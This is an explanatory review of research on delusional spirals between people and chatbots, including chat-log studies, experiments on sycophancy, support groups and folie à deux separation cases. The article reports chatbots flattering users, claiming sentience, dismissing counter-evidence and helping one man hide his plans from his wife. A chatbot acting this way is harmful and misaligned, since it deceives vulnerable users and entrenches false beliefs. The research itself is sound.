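# Does contact with other people break belief feedback loops formed with chatbots?

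## How a false belief grows between a person and a chatbot

Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude run on large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict which words come next. Hundreds of millions of people use them every week, for work and increasingly for advice and company. Since about 2023, journalists, families and clinicians have described users who became certain of something false over weeks of conversation, often with the chatbot's encouragement. Some believed that the chatbot was conscious, and others believed that they had worked out how to travel faster than light or had discovered a new branch of mathematics.

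It is not yet known whether friends, relatives and doctors interrupt this process. Nobody has run a controlled trial of how human contact affects delusions that people formed with a chatbot, so most of the evidence comes from related fields: formal models of opinion change, therapy for psychosis, the correction of misinformation, and research on cults, or high-control groups, which regulate their members' information, relationships and daily life. How far this evidence applies to chatbots depends on how the false belief grows.

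### Error, delusion and spiral

Most false beliefs are ordinary errors. Someone who has the wrong date for a meeting, for example, corrects it after checking the calendar. People may defend a strongly held belief for years and still give it up when the evidence against it is strong enough. The American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, by contrast, defines delusions as "fixed beliefs that are not amenable to change in light of conflicting evidence".

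In practice the boundary is a matter of degree. Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) note in *The Dynamics of Delusion* that delusional ideas are fairly common in the general population. Clinicians look at how much a person thinks about the idea (preoccupation), how certain the person is of it (conviction) and how much distress it causes. These can vary independently, so someone may be completely convinced that a chatbot is alive but hardly ever think about it.

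A delusional spiral is a series of chatbot conversations in which a person becomes highly confident in an implausible belief. The term describes a course of events and is not a diagnosis. A user might spend a month developing a theory of everything with a chatbot, then drop it in an afternoon when a physicist explains the mistake. That belief would not have been a delusion as the diagnostic manual defines it, because the user gave it up when corrected.

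The press usually calls these episodes "AI psychosis". The Wikipedia article *Chatbot psychosis* traces the idea to a 2023 editorial by the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard and notes that it is not a recognised diagnosis. Clinicians object to the label partly because psychosis normally includes hallucinations and disordered thinking as well as delusions, while a specialist quoted in Time saw "predominantly delusions, not the full gamut of psychosis" in the chatbot cases. They also object that the label implies the AI caused the illness. Slashdot reported that many researchers doubt a chatbot can induce delusions in someone who was not already vulnerable. For this reason Hamilton Morrin, a psychiatrist who reviewed media reports of the cases, prefers the more agnostic term "AI-associated delusions".

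Single cases rarely settle whether a chatbot caused a delusion. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis or mania who came to believe that she could communicate with her dead brother. The chatbot reassured her that she was not crazy, but she had also been sleeping very little, which can itself bring on psychosis. Technology has also long supplied the content of delusions. In 1919 the psychoanalyst Viktor Tausk described patients who falsely believed that an "influencing machine" was acting on them.

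### The belief feedback loop

*Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2026), by a group of psychiatrists, neuroscientists and AI researchers, gives the fullest account of how a chatbot might do more than supply the content of a false belief. *Folie à deux* is the psychiatric term for a delusion that two closely tied people share, usually because one passed it to the other. The paper describes a cycle in which a person states a belief, the chatbot affirms or extends it, and the person returns more certain.

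The cycle begins when a user tells the chatbot about a belief or suspicion, for instance that colleagues left them out of a lunch on purpose. The chatbot tends to validate it because of how it was trained. After a model learns to predict text, developers have people score samples of its answers, then adjust the model towards the answers that score well. People like to hear that they are right, so this process rewards sycophancy as well as the helpfulness the developers wanted. Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with, praise or validate the user regardless of the truth.

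The chatbot's reply then raises the user's conviction (how certain they are of the belief). The reply is fluent and sounds confident, and it looks like a second opinion from a well-read, sympathetic outsider, although much of it restates the user's own view in better prose. People also give extra weight to information that fits what they already think (confirmation bias). Now more certain, the user states the belief more firmly in the next message.

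At every turn, the software feeds the model the whole conversation so far, along with any hidden instructions and, in some products, stored notes about the user. The model then produces a reply that fits this input. By now the input contains both the user's firmer statement and the chatbot's earlier endorsement, so a reply that continues to agree fits better than one that disagrees, and the chatbot in effect moves along with the user, completing the feedback loop.

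An outside anchor is a person or source that influences the user but whose view does not shift with the user's. A friend is often one, but the loop tends to distance the user from such anchors. Dohnány and colleagues point out that a chatbot carries no risk of rejection and has no needs to negotiate, so a socially anxious user may come to prefer it to people. That user then has fewer occasions for reality testing, which means checking a belief against evidence or against what other people perceive and think. The user can also rewrite the chatbot's instructions or open a new conversation when an answer disappoints, which is not possible with a person.

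To test the mechanism, Dohnány and colleagues had one copy of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, play a user with some degree of paranoia and another play a chatbot with one of six personas, ranging from inquisitive to paranoia-reinforcing. Each of 300 conversations opened with the missed lunch and ran for ten turns, while a third copy rated every utterance for paranoia from 1 to 10. Each speaker's paranoia predicted the other's in the next utterance, with a coefficient of 0.450 from user to chatbot and 0.374 from chatbot to user. These results are good evidence about how such models adapt to the text they receive, but weak evidence about people, since no person took part. The team also calls many aspects of its proposal speculative. A formal model in which even ideally rational users spiral when a chatbot is sycophantic adds some theoretical support.

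### What real spirals look like

In March 2026, Moore, Mehta and colleagues published *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, a study of the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from a chatbot. Many came through the Human Line Project, a support organisation for such people. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. After reading the logs, the team defined 28 codes, each for one kind of behaviour by the user or the chatbot. They then used Google's Gemini 3 to apply the codes to every message and checked a sample of 560 annotations by hand.

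More than 70% of the chatbots' messages showed some form of sycophancy. On average across the participants, 65% of chatbot messages affirmed or encouraged the user, and 37.5% ascribed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas. The chatbot implied or claimed that it was conscious or had feelings in 21.2% of its messages, and 18 of the 19 people received such messages. All 19 treated the chatbot as sentient at some point. When a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 3.9 times as likely to claim sentience within the next three messages. After either side expressed romantic interest, conversations continued for more than twice as long.

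The rate for claims of sentience is more reliable than the rate for grand significance. In the hand check, human raters agreed with the software on 13 of the 14 messages it had flagged as claims of sentience, but on only 4 of the 13 it had flagged for grand significance, so the 37.5% may be much too high. Among the messages that Moore and colleagues could trace to a particular model, 81% came from conversations with GPT-4o, a markedly sycophantic model that OpenAI has since retired. The team also found sycophancy and delusions in the logs from its successor, GPT-5.

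In one log, the user told the chatbot about other people's views, but this did not break the loop. The user shared articles and accounts from personal contacts that contradicted the belief that the chatbot was sentient. The chatbot dismissed them and persuaded the user that they were in danger because they had discovered something others had worked hard to suppress. The software found at least five dismissals of counter-evidence in the logs of 16 of the 19 participants, but the hand-checked sample contained no clear example, so it can't be used to judge the accuracy of that count.

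### Measuring who influences whom

Flattery in the logs does not show that the flattery changed anyone's mind. The user might have formed the same beliefs by writing in a notebook. In April 2026, Mehta and colleagues used essentially the same 19 sets of logs (390,447 messages after their own processing) to study whether a delusional message from either the user or the chatbot makes a delusional message from the other more likely, and for how long.

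Their model has four pathways of influence: chatbot on human, human on chatbot, and each speaker on their own later messages. Every message gets a label, 1 if it endorses a delusion and 0 if it does not. For each pathway the model carries a running total of influence, *z*. Before each new message from the speaker under influence, the total takes in any fresh delusional messages, *u*, and then shrinks by a fixed proportion:

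z (now) = e^(−λ) × [ z (before) + u ]

The decay rate λ sets how fast the total shrinks. The half-life, ln 2 / λ, is the number of turns by the influenced speaker after which half of the influence has gone. The totals then enter the odds that the next message endorses a delusion. For a message from the user the equation is

log-odds = α + β₁ × z (chatbot on human) + β₂ × z (human on self)

where α is that user's baseline and each β is the strength of a pathway. A second equation of the same form covers the chatbot's messages. An increase of 0.5 in the log-odds multiplies the odds by about 1.65, and an increase of 2 multiplies them by 7.39. The estimates, averaged over participants, are these:

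| Pathway | Strength (β) | Decay rate (λ) | Half-life in turns | Average influence in the logs (log-odds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot on human | 1.25 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| Human on chatbot | 5.68 | 1.51 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot on itself | 1.25 | 0.27 | 2.52 | 1.09 |
| Human on self | 1.01 | 0.29 | 2.40 | 0.39 |

With these averages, one delusional message from the user multiplies the odds that the chatbot's next message is delusional by about 3.5. A delusional message from the chatbot multiplies the odds that the user's next message is delusional by only about 1.7, but this effect fades more slowly and is the larger of the two by the third turn.

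The strongest influence overall is that of the chatbot's earlier messages on its later ones. When delusional messages arrive faster than the effect of earlier ones wears off, the effects add up and last longer. A typical chatbot in this sample starts with a 7% chance of endorsing a delusion in any one message. After a long unbroken run of such messages, its own earlier output alone is estimated to raise that chance to about 81%. Mehta and colleagues conclude that a chatbot's consistency with its earlier replies sustains a delusion more than sycophancy does, and that developers should test whether a chatbot can recover after a bad answer as well as whether it avoids one.

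Users who have been writing delusional messages are also more likely to write another. The typical user's baseline chance of doing so is 5%. It is about 51% after a long run of the user's own delusional messages, and about 72% after an equally long run of endorsements by the chatbot. If these relationships were causal, much of the user's tendency to continue would remain after the chatbot was removed. In the actual logs, the user's and the chatbot's earlier messages contributed about equally to what the user wrote, partly because the chatbots endorsed delusions in 28.6% of their messages and the users in 15.3% of theirs.

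The central test compared the full model with a reduced version that had no pathway from chatbot to human, so the chatbot only echoed the user. The full model fitted far better (likelihood-ratio statistic 2,988.49 with 3 degrees of freedom, p < 0.001). With about 180,000 user messages, even a modest effect would pass this test, so the result is evidence that the pathway exists in the data but gives little indication of its size.

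The test shows that the chatbot's past messages help to predict the user's next message beyond what the user's own history predicts, but it does not prove that one causes the other. Something outside the chat, such as a developing manic episode or a week without sleep, could produce part of that pattern. The labelling could also produce part of it, because the software that labelled each message also saw the three messages before it. A delusional reply from the chatbot may have made an ambiguous message from the user look delusional as well. Human raters who checked the labels agreed with about two thirds of the user messages that the software had flagged.

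The sample also limits the finding, because logs donated as evidence of harm usually come from episodes that the user or a relative has already recognised as harmful. It leaves out people still inside a spiral and people who left one early, perhaps because a friend said something. A larger gap for the question of human contact is that the model counts endorsements of delusions but not refusals or corrections. It therefore gives no estimate of the effect of pushback, meaning any open expression of doubt or disagreement, from a gentle question to flat contradiction. The model also has no term for a third person, and it resets every running total when a new conversation starts. The study supports the existence of a two-way loop but has no data on how to break one.

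### How common the episodes are

Nobody has a count of delusional spirals, and the available figures measure different things. The most reliable comes from a hospital. For *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, Bergson and colleagues searched the health records of Vanderbilt University Medical Center for terms such as "ChatGPT". According to the Psychiatric News article *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026), 215,712 patients received mental health care there between December 2022 and April 2026, and the researchers classified 28 of them, or 0.013%, as having psychosis linked to chatbot use. Another 28 had delusions about AI with no sign that they had used it.

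Of the 28 patients with linked chatbot use, 61% were in their first episode of psychosis. In 64% of the cases the chatbot had worsened existing symptoms, and it had rarely set off new ones. This fits a loop that amplifies a belief better than one that creates it. Twenty-four of the cases came after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024. The researchers connect this with that model's sycophancy, though chatbot use was also growing fast in those years. The number of cases comes from a single centre and is probably too low, because a record search finds only patients whose clinicians mentioned AI in their notes.

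Estimates from outside the clinic are less certain. *In search of AI psychosis*, by the blogger lennxa, describes a survey in which the writer Scott Alexander asked his readers about cases among their friends and family. From 4,156 responses, he estimated a yearly incidence between 1 in 100,000 on a strict definition and 1 in 10,000 on a loose one. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's users show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. That would be roughly 630,000 people, including those who were unwell for unrelated reasons, based on the more than 900 million weekly users cited in Tech Policy Press's *We need to know more about how AI is affecting mental health*. Anthropic's researchers studied Claude conversations and found a severe potential for distorting the user's grasp of reality in fewer than one in a thousand, according to Futurism. They also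 found that moderate and severe cases of what they call disempowerment rose between late 2024 and late 2025.

Clinicians disagree about how common these episodes are. In a 2026 American Psychological Association survey of more than 1,200 psychologists, 15% said that patients were developing distorted thinking or delusions in connection with chatbots (Scientific American, *1 in 3 psychologists say their patients use AI as a second therapist*). Each of them may have had only one such patient in mind. John Torous, a psychiatrist at Harvard Medical School, expected a wave of patients after the press reports, but told the Harvard Gazette that it never came (*What to make of AI psychosis*, 2026). Both accounts can be right if most spirals never lead to a hospital visit. These episodes are probably rare for any one user but numerous in total, though the total is uncertain by at least a factor of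 ten.

### Three outcomes and four answers

"Breaking the loop" can mean that the belief stops escalating, that the person becomes less sure of it, or that the person does not relapse in the following months by returning to the belief or the chatbot. Escalation stops when the belief no longer grows in certainty or scope, even if the person still holds it. Evidence for one of these outcomes is often poor evidence for another. A user may stop escalating because a brother took away the laptop, yet remain entirely convinced. Someone who concedes the point over dinner may still reopen the conversation that night.

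The three also differ in difficulty. An expert interviewed for the National Academy of Medicine's *What is AI Psychosis?* says that once delusions reach full conviction, psychosis is treatable but not reversible, and the person remains vulnerable to relapse. This view concerns psychotic illness, and many people in a spiral never reach that point. Some of those who gave their logs to Moore and colleagues had come to see that they had been deluded. Still, the expert's account suggests that a conversation with a friend that could help a lot in the second week would do very little by the tenth.

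Researchers, clinicians and former users give four different answers to the question of what other people contribute:

- Other people supply the missing check, because they can act as outside anchors where the chatbot shifts with the user.
- Separation does the work, meaning that the belief weakens once the person ends or sharply cuts contact with the chatbot, and other people help mainly by bringing that about.
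- Disagreement works whoever voices it, so that a fact-check or a chatbot that pushes back could do as much as a friend.
- Other people often cannot get through, because by the time they speak up the person has stopped trusting them or has folded their doubts into the belief.

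## The view that other people supply the missing check

People rarely judge an unusual idea alone. Someone who thinks they have broken modern encryption will usually mention it to a partner or a colleague before calling the government. The listener may be doubtful, bored or alarmed, and the speaker can learn from each reaction. If a friend changes the subject, the idea is probably less interesting than it seemed, and if the friend asks whether the speaker has been sleeping, something else may be wrong. A friend can act as an outside check because the speaker has little control over these reactions.

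On this view, a delusional spiral grows because the chatbot replaces a human listener but does not react like one. The user can talk an idea over without the awkwardness of doing so with a person. Myra Cheng, a computer scientist quoted by Stanford University (2026), worries that AI "makes it really easy to avoid friction with other people", because such friction can be productive. *They thought they were making technological breakthroughs. It was an AI-sparked delusion*, a CNN report by Gold (2025), quotes the psychiatrist Keith Sakata, who had admitted 12 patients whose psychosis was partly worsened by chatbots. Sakata accepts that a chatbot can meet a lonely person's need for validation, but warns that "without a human in the loop" delusions may grow stronger.

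Some of the strongest supporters of this view have been through a spiral themselves. Chad Nicholls, a software engineer who believed for months that he was teaching AI to feel empathy, says in Harrison Dupré's *Meet the Group Breaking People Out of AI Delusions*: "At no point does the model ever give you friction." Allan Brooks, a Canadian recruiter whose spiral ended after he consulted a second chatbot, says in NPR's *AI chatbots upended their lives. Now they're finding support from each other* (2026) that if such spirals were a disease, "the cure is human connection".

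If this view is right, people should agree less readily than chatbots do, and someone who meets less agreement should end up less certain. Having close friends should also offer some protection. Experiments provide evidence on each prediction, though none involved people with delusions.

### How readily people and chatbots agree

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, gave 11 language models 11,587 prompts about personal situations and counted how often the models endorsed what the user had done or planned to do. On average, the models did so 49% more often than people, even when the user described deception or illegal acts. Some of the prompts came from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and readers vote on who was in the wrong. The team chose 2,000 posts in which readers had blamed the poster, and the models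 sided with the poster in 51% of them.

One person asked whether it had been all right to hang their rubbish on a tree in a park that had no bins. According to The Decoder, the top-voted human reply was that the lack of bins meant visitors should take their rubbish with them. GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable" and the lack of bins unfortunate.

These results come from comparing chatbots with strangers. For general advice, Cheng and colleagues took their human answers from top-voted Reddit comments and professional columnists, who risk little by being blunt. A spouse has to live with the user and may go along with an odd theory out of kindness or tiredness, so the gap between chatbots and people close to the user could be smaller. The team also ran its tests in 2025, on models that have since been overtaken. But *DelusionEval* (2026) tested newer chatbots on conversation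 histories from 18 people who reported spirals, and found that the chatbots still show the behaviours typical of those conversations.

### What agreement does to certainty

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a conflict where Reddit readers had judged them to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either affirmed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, participants spent eight turns discussing a real conflict from their past with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat their actions as either justified or unjustified. Everyone then rated on a seven-point scale how right they had been and how willing they were to apologise or make amends. The table shows how many points the ratings differed between affirming and critical replies.

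| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, with a warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 |
| Imagined conflict, with the reply labelled human or AI | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 |

A single conversation therefore shifted people's certainty about an event in their own lives by about one point in seven. This is good evidence that a listener's stance matters, at least for the ambiguous, low-stakes conflicts that the team chose. It is weaker evidence that flattery increases certainty, because no group received a neutral reply and the criticism may have caused much of the difference. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) included a neutral comparison in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. In their study of 1,099 people,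 one conversation with a sycophantic chatbot did not make participants blame the other party more or consider that person's perspective less. The two teams measured different things, but the contrast suggests that open disapproval explains part of the effect in the table. If so, a friend who disagrees openly could help reduce someone's certainty.

The experiment with labelled replies fits less well with the view that the check has to be human. An AI wrote every reply, but the researchers told some participants that a person had written theirs and told others that an AI had. Participants trusted the supposed person more and were more willing to return to them for advice. Yet the label made no significant difference to how right participants felt or how willing they were to make amends. Friends and chatbots might therefore do equal harm when they agree with someone and equal good when they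 criticise. People still have an important role, because in practice they disagree more often than chatbots do and users may keep listening to them for longer.

### When the other party is a person

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) compared human and machine influence more directly through a series of experiments with 1,401 participants. In the main experiment, people saw sets of 12 faces for half a second each and judged whether the faces looked more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half of the sets were sadder, but a first group of 50 people called 53% of all the sets sad. The researchers trained an image-recognition program on these answers, and it exaggerated the error, calling about 65% of the sets sad.

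A new group of 50 people then did the task 300 times. Each time they gave their own answer, saw the program's answer and could change their mind. Before they saw any of the program's answers, they had called 49.9% of the sets sad. The rate rose to 56.3% while they were seeing its answers (d = 0.84 standard deviations, a large difference) and reached 61.4% in the last block of trials. They had learned the program's bias and were applying it before they saw its answer.

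In a parallel version, people took the program's place. After studying the first group's answers, they called 54.8% of new sets sad, barely more than the first group had. When the researchers showed these people's answers to another 50 participants, the rate of "sad" answers barely changed, from 50.6% to 51.5%. People did not amplify the small error as the program had. This is the best experimental support for the idea that contact with other people limits errors, although part of the difference must come from the human partners starting out less biased than the program.

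Participants were also much less willing to accept correction from a person than from the program. Those who saw the program's answers changed their own in 32.7% of the trials where it disagreed with them, compared with 11.3% for those who saw another person's answers. Most of this difference came from how the answers were labelled. When the researchers presented the program's answers as a person's, the rate fell to 16.8%, and when they presented a person's answers as an AI's, it rose to 31.8%. The reluctance that keeps people from adopting a stranger's mistakes may also lead them to dismiss a friend's warning.

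Labels strongly affected how people judged faces but had little effect on how they judged a quarrel, possibly because people expect a machine to be better than a person at a rapid visual task but have no such expectation about apologies. A user who regards a chatbot as a superior mathematician may be closer to the case of judging faces. Neither experiment involved a friend, and Glickman and Sharot's participants had no stake in whether the faces were sad.

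### Turning to a friend after the chatbot

The most direct test would have people discuss a belief with a sycophantic chatbot and then with another person, and measure whether their certainty falls. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment. Ibrahim and colleagues came closest, in five studies with 3,075 people. In one, 592 participants talked through a personal problem with either a sycophantic or a neutral version of GPT-4o, then predicted how a conversation about the problem would go with a friend, partner or relative of their choice.

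People who had used the sycophantic version expected to need more effort to make the friend understand (d = 0.18). They also felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough (d = 0.26). Both effects are small, and the conversation with the friend never took place. But a friend can only check an idea the user brings to them, and the results suggest that flattery makes users slightly less likely to bring one.

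A longer study followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Participants who discussed personal problems with the sycophantic chatbot became a little less satisfied with their real social life than those who used the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). They spent as much time with other people, and they did not feel significantly more certain of their views. The effects were similar for people with strong and weak social networks, which is weak evidence against the idea that having friends is enough protection. However, the study measured attitudes to relationships in the general population and did not measure delusions.

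### The Human Line Project

Outside the laboratory, the view rests largely on the experience of the Human Line Project. Etienne Brisson, a young business owner from Quebec, started it in spring 2025 after a relative became convinced that ChatGPT was sentient and spent three weeks in hospital. Brisson found few resources for families, so he searched Reddit for similar stories and asked the people who posted them to fill in a form. He told NPR that he wrote to about 25 people in the first week and got around ten responses, which described six deaths or hospitalisations. A small Reddit chat grew out of this and later moved to Discord, a group text and voice platform.

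The support group had about two dozen active members in July 2025 and nearly 200 by the end of that year. In 2026, CBS News' *She waited for a soulmate who never showed up* reported over 300. The latest count, in The Hustle's *Meet the guys you call when AI breaks your brain*, is about 400, with about 20 people attending meetings each week. Many members are relatives or friends, so fewer have been through a spiral themselves. The project also collects accounts of harm, and *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) is based on 185 of them.

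Newcomers first meet a moderator on a video call and then write an introduction for the other members. Moderators tightened this screening after several people in crisis joined, posted long AI-generated messages about their beliefs and argued that the beliefs were true. Relatives have their own channels, because it can be painful for someone whose marriage has just ended to hear another member speak fondly of a chatbot. The two groups still meet on a weekly call. One member told NPR that listening to families gave him a chance to see "where it goes" if he did not stop.

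The group's moderators say that it has pulled several people back from the edge of a breakdown. By their account, arguments help less than seeing how similar other users' stories are. Many users in a spiral believe that the chatbot chose them for a unique task. In the group, they read one introduction after another from people whose chatbots gave them the same kind of task, often in similar words. Brooks told Harrison Dupré that some newcomers only read for a few days, or join a call with camera and microphone off, before they recognise the pattern. An ordinary circle of friends can offer the opinion that a belief is wrong, but could not supply the evidence about how chatbots behave that 50 near-identical stories provide.

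### James and the newspaper article

The case of James, a married father from upstate New York who works in technology and goes by his middle name in press reports, shows how recognition can work. In May 2025 he began philosophical conversations with ChatGPT about the nature of AI. Within weeks he believed the chatbot was alive and he had to free it from OpenAI, and he spent about $900 on a computer to house it in his basement. He told his wife he was building something like Amazon's Alexa. The chatbot praised this as a "disarming" choice and, as Gold reports, helped him keep the real purpose from her.

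Nine weeks in, James read a New York Times article about Brooks, who had come to believe that he and ChatGPT had made a dangerous mathematical discovery. About halfway through, James realized the same thing had happened to him, and by the end he wanted to talk to a professional. He sent the article to some friends, who had known he was excited about an AI project but not what he believed about it. They replied with short messages of sympathy. James then contacted the support group mentioned in the article, and he is now one of its moderators.

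James had a wife and friends throughout those nine weeks, but he hid the belief from them, so they could not test it. By the time he told his friends, he had already stopped believing it. The article gave him an outside check because it described another man's experience and did not change to suit him. It also did not accuse him of anything, which left him free to draw the conclusion himself. His case supports the view that evidence from other people can break a loop, but not the view that a conversation with a friend will.

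### Members who already had doubts

The main objection to the group's claim is that its members are a selected sample. People who remain convinced have little reason to look for a recovery group, and those who join may have been recovering anyway. The published stories support this objection. Nicholls recognised himself in a television report about Brooks and contacted him afterwards. Micky Small, a Los Angeles writer, waited in a bookshop for a soulmate ChatGPT had promised her, and told CBS News that her spiral ended when nobody came. Longmore reports in *Delusion, paranoia, spiralling* that Adam Thomas began to doubt his mission on the night he was stranded in the Oregon desert. A relative then helped him get home, and he joined the group later. In these accounts, and in those of James and Brooks, the break did not start with a friend, a relative or the group.

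Brisson and Brooks acknowledged to Harrison Dupré that they have the most success with people who have already started to doubt. Brooks also said that for every email from someone like Nicholls, he gets another from a person still in a spiral, who insists that he was never delusional and was right all along. The story that helped James and Nicholls break free evidently does not persuade many others, and those people do not appear among the group's members.

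Research that recruits through such groups, as Moore and colleagues partly did for their chat logs, has the same bias. For *Understanding Lived Experiences During Maladaptive Human-Chatbot Interactions*, Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine people from an online community of former spiralers for 60 to 90 minutes each. Many had begun with practical tasks and drifted into working on grand theories with the chatbot, whose praise sometimes made it seem what Yang and colleagues call an "intellectual authority". Interviewees also described rejecting concerns raised by people around them, including relatives. These users had a human check, and it failed. Nine retrospective interviews cannot show how common this is, but such cases are a serious problem for any account in which the check is simply missing.

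### Shame and relapse

The group may be more useful after the belief has begun to weaken. Someone who leaves a spiral may have lost savings, a job or a marriage over something that now looks absurd, and Brooks says he had suicidal thoughts when his belief collapsed. Meeting others who went through the same thing can ease the shame. Brisson told The Hustle that members look at each other, see that the others are neither crazy nor stupid, and conclude the same about themselves. Feeling less ashamed may also make it easier to tell a spouse or a doctor what happened.

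The group also tries to prevent relapse. Brooks has seen people join half convinced, return to their chatbot and reappear three days later. Moderators contact those who leave to make sure they know they can come back. Members are online at all hours, so someone who wants to talk at two in the morning has an alternative to the chatbot. Here, human contact helps by replacing the chatbot's company rather than by checking beliefs. The need for company can outlast the belief. Brisson's relative now accepts that the AI was not sentient, but Brisson thinks he still feels "some craving, or some wish that it was real". Nobody has published a comparison, so it is unknown whether members relapse less often than similar people who never joined.

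## The view that separation from the chatbot does the work

If people relapse soon after going back to a chatbot, the time away from it may have helped them more than their contact with other people did. On this view, a false belief fades without steady reinforcement, and separation from the chatbot removes that reinforcement. A brother who took away the laptop without discussing the belief would then do more good than one who argued against it.

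Hart (2025) reports in *Chatbots Can Trigger a Mental Health Crisis* that some psychiatrists' clearest recommendation for someone in crisis is to stop using the chatbot, which fits this view. The Stanford psychiatrist Nina Vasan told Hart that stopping can hurt like a breakup or even a bereavement. Hart adds that it can bring significant improvement, especially when users also reconnect with people and seek professional help. It is therefore unclear how much of the improvement comes from stopping.

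If separation from the chatbot is the main reason users' beliefs weaken, users who lose the chatbot should become less certain even if they gain no new company, and those who gain company but keep using the chatbot should improve very little. Most of the evidence comes from patients with folie à deux, whom psychiatrists have tried separating for well over a century.

### Four forms of shared delusion

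The French psychiatrists Lasègue and Falret introduced the term "folie à deux" in 1877. They described a more active and intelligent person (the inducer) who imposes a delusion on a more passive one (the secondary), according to *Folie a Deux* (Bhutani and Huremovic, 2021). The two live closely together without outside influence, and the delusion is plausible enough to appeal to their shared hopes and fears. Lasègue and Falret thought the secondary was mentally sound and would drop the belief soon after separation from the inducer.

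Later psychiatrists described pairs who did not fit this picture. In 1942 Alexander Gralnick reviewed 103 cases and sorted shared delusions into four forms. Sharon's clinical reference article *Shared Psychotic Disorder*, last updated in 2018, still uses this classification.

| Form | How the pair come to share the belief | Expected result of separation |
|---|---|---|
| Imposed (*folie imposée*) | A person with psychosis passes a delusion to someone who is mentally sound | The secondary's belief disappears |
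| Communicated (*folie communiquée*) | The secondary resists for a long time, then adopts the delusion | The secondary's belief persists |
| Simultaneous (*folie simultanée*) | Two predisposed people develop the same delusion at the same time | Little change, since neither caught it from the other |
| Induced (*folie induite*) | A person who already has psychosis takes on new delusions from another | The new delusions may fade, but the psychosis remains |

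Only the definitions of the imposed and communicated forms include the result of separation. The results for the simultaneous and induced forms are inferences from how the belief arises.

The scheme is hard to test because the outcome is part of the definition. A doctor can be sure that a delusion was imposed only after the secondary has recovered away from the inducer, so imposed delusions by definition fade after separation. A more useful figure would be the share of all shared delusions that fade after separation.

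Applied to chatbots, the scheme predicts that separation would help some users more than others. Someone who accepted the chatbot's claims at once would resemble the secondary in the imposed form and should recover soon after losing access. Someone who questioned the claims for weeks before accepting them would be closer to the communicated form and might keep the belief long after the last conversation.

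### What the case reviews counted

Two reviews of published cases come close to the useful figure but do not supply it. Silveira and Seeman (1995), in *Shared psychotic disorder*, covered reports from 1942 to 1993. Arnone, Patel and Tan (2006), in *The nosological significance of Folie à Deux*, continued the search to 2005. They found 64 cases and kept the 42 that met their criteria, which excluded cases with more than one secondary. This is how doctors treated the 42 pairs:

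| Treatment | Inducers | Secondaries |
|---|---|---|
| Separation only | 5 | 8 |
| Separation and medication | 14 | 13 |
| Medication alone | 30 | 26 |
| Psychotherapy | 2 | 6 |

Each column adds up to more than 42, so some patients appear in more than one row, and "medication alone" cannot always mean that a patient received nothing else. Even so, the table implies that doctors separated at most 21 of the 42 secondaries as part of their treatment. Eight secondaries had separation only, but Arnone and colleagues did not report how many patients recovered on each treatment.

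Arnone and colleagues conclude that separation is not enough to treat every secondary. The table supports this only weakly, because it shows what doctors prescribed, not what patients needed. Sharon goes further, writing that separation alone is insufficient because secondaries most often recover after separation and antipsychotic drugs together. But when a patient receives both at once, nobody can tell whether either alone would have been enough.

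A better argument against relying on separation is that 12 of the 42 secondaries had another diagnosis, which was schizophrenia in six cases. Arnone and colleagues suggest that contact with the inducer may only trigger an illness that the secondary would have developed anyway. If so, separation would remove the trigger but leave the illness. The same could be true of chatbot users who were already becoming unwell.

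Most of the pairs in both reviews were socially isolated. Arnone and colleagues counted 27 of their 42 pairs, or 64.3%. For the earlier period, Silveira and Seeman give 67.3%, although Arnone and colleagues quote 84% from the same review. Neither review had a comparison group of isolated pairs who never shared a delusion, so the figures don't measure how much isolation raises the risk. If it does raise the risk, ending the isolation may be part of the cure. A secondary who goes into hospital leaves the isolation and the inducer on the same day, so a recovery there is about equally good evidence for separation and for the view that other people supply the missing check.

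### The twin sisters and the magic man

One of the more persuasive cases for separation comes from a New York hospital. *Delusions of a Magic Man Shared by Codependent Twin Sisters* (Shaikh and Lai, 2022) describes identical twins, aged 62, who came to the emergency department together. Both believed that a "magic man" lived in their bodies and made them weak. The twin who passed on the delusion had had schizophrenia since she was 18, while her sister's psychosis had begun at 52. They had always lived together, and after their mother died when they were 50, they withdrew from other people and depended on each other more.

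The hospital placed the sisters in separate units. On arrival, both had scored 6 on a standard severity scale, where 7 is the worst. By the second day, the secondary's delusions had improved significantly, while the inducer's faded slowly over a week of treatment with the antipsychotic risperidone. But the secondary had started a low dose of another antipsychotic, paliperidone, that same day. She recovered unusually fast for someone on such a drug, but one cannot conclude from this admission alone that separation was the cause.

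The sisters' history is stronger evidence than a single recovery because the secondary appeared to improve repeatedly when separated from her twin. Their relatives said that her delusions grew more intense around her twin, and that she denied having any when the two were apart. Records from earlier hospital stays also showed that she recovered soon after separation, while the inducer remained ill. But she may also have received medication and rest during those stays, and she may have denied delusions that she still held.

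Shaikh and Lai classify the case as imposed because the secondary recovered so quickly. But she had already had her own psychotic diagnosis for ten years, which points to the induced form under the traditional definitions. They also warn that her delusion could return whenever she was near her sister, with whom she lived. If so, separation suppressed the belief only while the sisters were apart.

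### Separation without drugs, and recovery without separation

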